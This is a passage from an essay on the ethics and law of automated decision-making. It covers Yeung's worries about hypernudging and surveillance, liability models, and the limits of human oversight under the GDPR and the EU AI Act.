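Yeung mainly objects that these techniques exploit mental shortcuts instead of giving people reasons. In *Five fears about mass predictive personalisation in an age of surveillance capitalism*, Yeung (2018) uses the example of a Savile Row tailor to respond to a possible objection from shopkeepers that sellers have always arranged their shelves to sell more, and that customers can still walk past. The tailor's client says what he wants, which may be unlike anything he has bought before. An online service instead infers what its users want, often before they ask for anything, and adjusts what they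 see to suit the company's goals.

The reply works better against some services than others. A driver using Google Maps has chosen her destination, and the constant adjustment helps her reach it. Personalisation seems most objectionable when the company's goal conflicts with the user's and the user cannot tell, as when a shop learns to time its offers to a customer's low moods. Yeung also argues mostly from how these systems work and gives few measurements of how much they change behaviour.

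Yeung doubts that consent solves the problem. She cites a study's estimate that reading every online privacy policy one meets would take 244 hours a year. Agreeing to share data also does not mean agreeing to be deceived. If a platform announced that its news feed favours certain election candidates, users who stayed might count as consenting, but only if they had read the notice.

### Surveillance and collective harm

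A company needs data about many people to predict what one person will do, so large-scale personalisation depends on watching whole populations, which Yeung calls "dataveillance". Companies can combine individually harmless records to infer intimate facts, such as sexual orientation. Someone who shares little is still exposed, because a company can compare what it knows about them with what similar people have revealed.

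Surveillance can harm people before anyone makes a decision about them. In the Council of Europe study, Yeung cites evidence that some Americans declined genetic tests that might have helped their treatment, because they feared how employers or life insurers would use the results.

Personalisation can also hide unfair treatment from the people it affects. If an online shop offers a kettle to one customer for £30 and to another for £38, neither will know unless they compare what they were offered. Yeung points out that when a shop charges everyone the same, customers who hunt for bargains help to keep prices down for those who don't. Once the shop can tell the two groups apart, it can charge more to people who rarely compare prices, many of whom are old, poor or unused to the internet. People are also unlikely to notice when they aren't shown an advertisement. Yeung cites a study by researchers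 at Carnegie Mellon University in which men saw advertisements for high-paying jobs six times as often as women did.

In these cases the losses still fall on individuals, and an investigator with everyone's data could identify who paid too much. Other losses are harder to assign to particular people. A platform that slightly reorders the political news millions of people see might change the result of an election, even though no single voter could show that the reordering made a difference. Privacy can erode in a similar way. Yeung quotes the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which complains that politicians hold separate "mini debates" about each new form of surveillance. Security or economic interests usually win each one, and nobody debates the combined effect of all the surveillance.

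## Legal safeguards and the case for human oversight

The last part of Yeung's chapter is about how societies should respond to these worries. Its headings describe a move from "data ethics" to institutional safeguards, and a vocabulary of justice, rights, risks, harms and wrongs. According to the abstract of *Why worry about decision-making by machine?*, legal scholars already use such concepts to work out which legal or regulatory mechanism could deal with a given problem. For example, if the benefits agency violated Ruth's right to a hearing, a court or tribunal can apply the law on hearings, but she may have nowhere to take her complaint if the agency only departed from its own ethics statement.

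In the Council of Europe study, Yeung explains why she would not rely on ethics codes. Technology companies that adopt them accept that they have duties, but the codes typically include no enforcement or sanctions. She would have more confidence in standards that outsiders helped to set and that independent investigators checked. Even a good code mainly sets out how developers should behave in future, and doesn't settle who is responsible when something has already gone wrong.

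### Responsibility for wrongs and for harms

The difference between wrongs and harms matters in practice because responsibility for violating a right needs no proof of fault. Yeung compares it to trespass. Someone who walks across a field without the owner's consent is trespassing even if she is blameless. Likewise, if Ruth had a right to a hearing and didn't get one, she does not have to prove that a programmer was careless or that anyone at the agency foresaw the problem.

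The claimant still has to prove that her rights were violated, which may be the most difficult step. States can lawfully restrict some human rights, such as freedom of expression, if the restriction has a legal basis and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. An agency that loses the argument about fault could therefore still win the case because the restriction was lawful.

The four models that Yeung outlines for tangible harm, all from English and American law, differ in what the injured person has to show.

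| Model | What the injured person must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention or culpability | Someone acted voluntarily and knew the relevant facts | A developer builds a program to commit fraud |
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk | A carmaker ignores the chance that its software will misread odd shapes |
| Strict liability | Someone caused the harm, whether or not they were at fault | A manufacturer's defective product injures a customer |
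| Compulsory insurance | The technology caused the harm | A fund pays victims even if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt |

Strict liability can still leave room for dispute. The self-driving Uber car arguably had no defect, because it worked as its developers intended, but it was arguably also unfit for the road.

Courts deal better with large losses to a few people than with small losses to many. A customer who paid £8 too much for a kettle is unlikely to sue, even if a million others overpaid too. Yeung therefore wants safeguards that work before anyone complains, such as assessments of a system's likely effect on human rights and audits of how it performs.

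### What people expect of an overseer

Lawmakers have often chosen a different safeguard, human oversight, in which people monitor, review or can override an automated system. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three claims in the academic literature about how this makes AI fairer: an overseer can correct errors and bias, the law can hold a person liable but not a machine, and a person can bring empathy to a decision by noticing circumstances that the system does not account for.

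Corrêa and colleagues organise these claims around fairness, but the claims can be roughly matched to Yeung's list of concerns. Correcting errors and bias addresses two of her concerns about outcomes. Having someone to hold liable addresses the worry that no human can take responsibility, and empathy addresses the worry about dehumanised decisions. An overseer who talks to claimants might also give them a hearing and reasons. None of the claims matches her concerns about hypernudging and mass surveillance. When an online shop rearranges itself for every visitor, a person can monitor the software as a whole but can't sensibly approve each screen.

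### Correcting errors and bias

The main obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than they should. An official at Ruth's agency might overlook an obvious fraud because the program did not flag it, or stop an honest claimant's payments because the program flagged them, even though the file shows that their claim is sound.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms in ways they mostly cannot. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as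 they were.

People can also disagree with software for bad reasons. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a recommendation even when it is wrong. Green reports a more encouraging result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

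Human oversight is difficult partly because of the job itself. An agency usually buys a program because it predicts better than its officials do, then asks those officials to spot its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer at Ruth's agency overturns one in three of the fraud program's flags. If she cannot tell good flags from bad ones, she will clear 165 of the 495 honest claimants and 30 of the 90 fraudulent ones. The other 330 honest claimants still lose their payments, and only 15% of the remaining flags are right, the same share as before. The smaller group still suffers three-fifths of the mistakes.

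The example shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. As Green notes, some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the software too often. But the reviewer in this example disagrees with the software a third of the time without improving accuracy.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.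 Automation bias may therefore not explain all of the failure, since an overseer who cares more about profit than fairness could notice a discriminatory pattern and do nothing about it.

Overseers also need to know why the system reached its result. The Dutch tax authority used a program to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent, and the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications by hand but could not see why an application had scored high, as Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). They could check a family's paperwork, but they could not see that nationality had contributed to the score. The program was part of a wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents and the government resigned in January 2021.

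Better-designed oversight can probably do more. Green and Corrêa et al. both discuss having officials form a preliminary view before they see the program's answer, and Green cites evidence that this can improve decisions. But it costs roughly as much as having officials decide alone, so agencies that automate to save money have a reason to avoid it.

### Taking responsibility

A person can easily be made answerable for a machine's decisions without having much control over them. Yeung borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish to describe people whose main function is to absorb blame. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disengaged as designed, and the surprised pilots had to take over amid alarms and confusing readings. Reporters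 concentrated on the pilots' errors and wrote little about how automation had made those errors more likely.

Overseers may also be afraid to intervene. Yeung quotes the philosophers Johnson and Powers, who predicted that air traffic controllers supervising an automated system would see intervention as morally risky. A controller who overrides the computer becomes responsible for the outcome, when she could otherwise have said she trusted the system. An official at Ruth's agency has much the same incentive, especially if her manager will ask about a fraudulent claim she cleared but never about an honest one she stopped.

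Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The officers could have investigated better, but the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and senior people had decided to use it.

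Green's larger complaint is that requiring oversight can make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that is allowed to change sentences raises the worries that troubled the court. This argument is slightly overstated, since judges routinely consider evidence that can tip a close case but does not determine the outcome by itself. But Green is right that a judge's discretion does not improve an inaccurate score.

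The legal argument for oversight is also weaker than it looks, because an institution can be held legally responsible without an overseer. For example, the agency may be liable as the employer if one of its officials acts unlawfully at work. An overseer could still review Ruth's file, explain the refusal and change it if it is wrong, but only with enough time, information and authority.

### Empathy

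Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that he has been caring for his siblings, and extends his deadlines. A program that uses only marks would penalise him. The example is persuasive, partly because the teacher can ask questions and has the power to act on the answers. Ruth's official has less discretion. Under the rule, someone who can do a desk job does not qualify, however sorry he feels for her. He could refuse her kindly, tell her about other support, or notice that she had misunderstood a question on the form.

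Empathy can also be unfair. Officials may find it easier to sympathise with claimants who resemble them or who describe their troubles well, and a claimant who gets no sympathy may reasonably ask why someone else did. This is a reason to limit officials' discretion and record how they use it, but it doesn't show that agencies should do without discretion.

### The case against a right to a human decision

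Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* argues that no general right to a human decision is justified where machines are suited to the task. For many predictions, machines make fewer mistakes than people, and adding a human can make the results worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places.

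Huq considers a hard case for this view. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and no one discovered the mistake until a conscientious employee looked into it. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but thinks it can mislead, because a human reviewer who catches this mistake might make others that nobody writes about, and a legal system should take all errors into account.

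Huq is equally sceptical about dignity. Welfare applicants may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger rank them and discuss their failings, and may prefer a machine that does not judge them. He suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker could be a habit that the next generation will not share. In place of a right to a human decision, he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed data and meets common industry standards.

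Huq and Green draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Huq wants the law to encourage better machines. Green would require an agency, before using a system, to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to win public approval. In Green's view, adding a human overseer should not make an otherwise unacceptable system acceptable.

The process-based concerns are a reply to Huq, because even a well-calibrated machine could leave Ruth without a hearing or reasons. Huq says that such a machine must meet standards of due process, privacy and equality, but he mostly leaves defining those standards to later work. If due process includes a chance to answer the evidence, Huq's own standards may give defenders of human decisions much of what they want.

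The reply supports a narrower right than having a human make every decision. Much of the evidence against overseers comes from people second-guessing a prediction, often with little information the program lacked. In Taylor's case, by contrast, the employee found a factual mistake in the record. An agency could let claimants correct their records and present new facts to an official who can change the result, while discouraging officials from overriding scores on a hunch. This would probably avoid much of the extra error Huq fears, and it would give people like Ruth a hearing.

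A right to review after the decision would not help everyone. Green points out that it puts the burden on people the decision has already hurt. Many of them won't know about the right or won't have the means to use it, and their rent may be due before anyone replies. Huq also accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. The case for a human decision-maker is therefore stronger for some benefit decisions, such as whether it is reasonable to expect a parent to leave a sick child to go to work.

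### The law on human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on how much a human is involved. EU data protection authorities advised that token involvement is not enough to take a decision outside the article, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result.

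The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), issued on 7 December 2023, closed another gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and the court had to determine whether SCHUFA had made a decision about her or had merely advised the bank. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer who simply follows the score therefore does not take the whole process outside Article 22. Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as requiring human involvement that can really influence the outcome.

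Legislators have meanwhile moved towards permitting more automation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on significant automated decisions with permission to make them, provided that people can learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, and a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the EU's GDPR as a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. Its draft would also let companies automate decisions needed for a contract even if a human could have made them.

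The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used for public benefits and credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and disregard its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require an official to approve each decision, so an agency could fully automate its refusals and still comply. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as benefits and credit, they would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

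Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that this duty belongs with the developer. The developer controls the screen that an official looks at, but the official's employer controls her training, targets and workload, which can also affect how readily she defers to the software. The employer must choose competent overseers and support them, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on the developer.

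Corrêa and colleagues add that the Act does not expressly require overseers to have enough time. An agency that gave one official sixty files a day would still have to show that she could oversee the system effectively, but Article 14 sets no maximum number of files.
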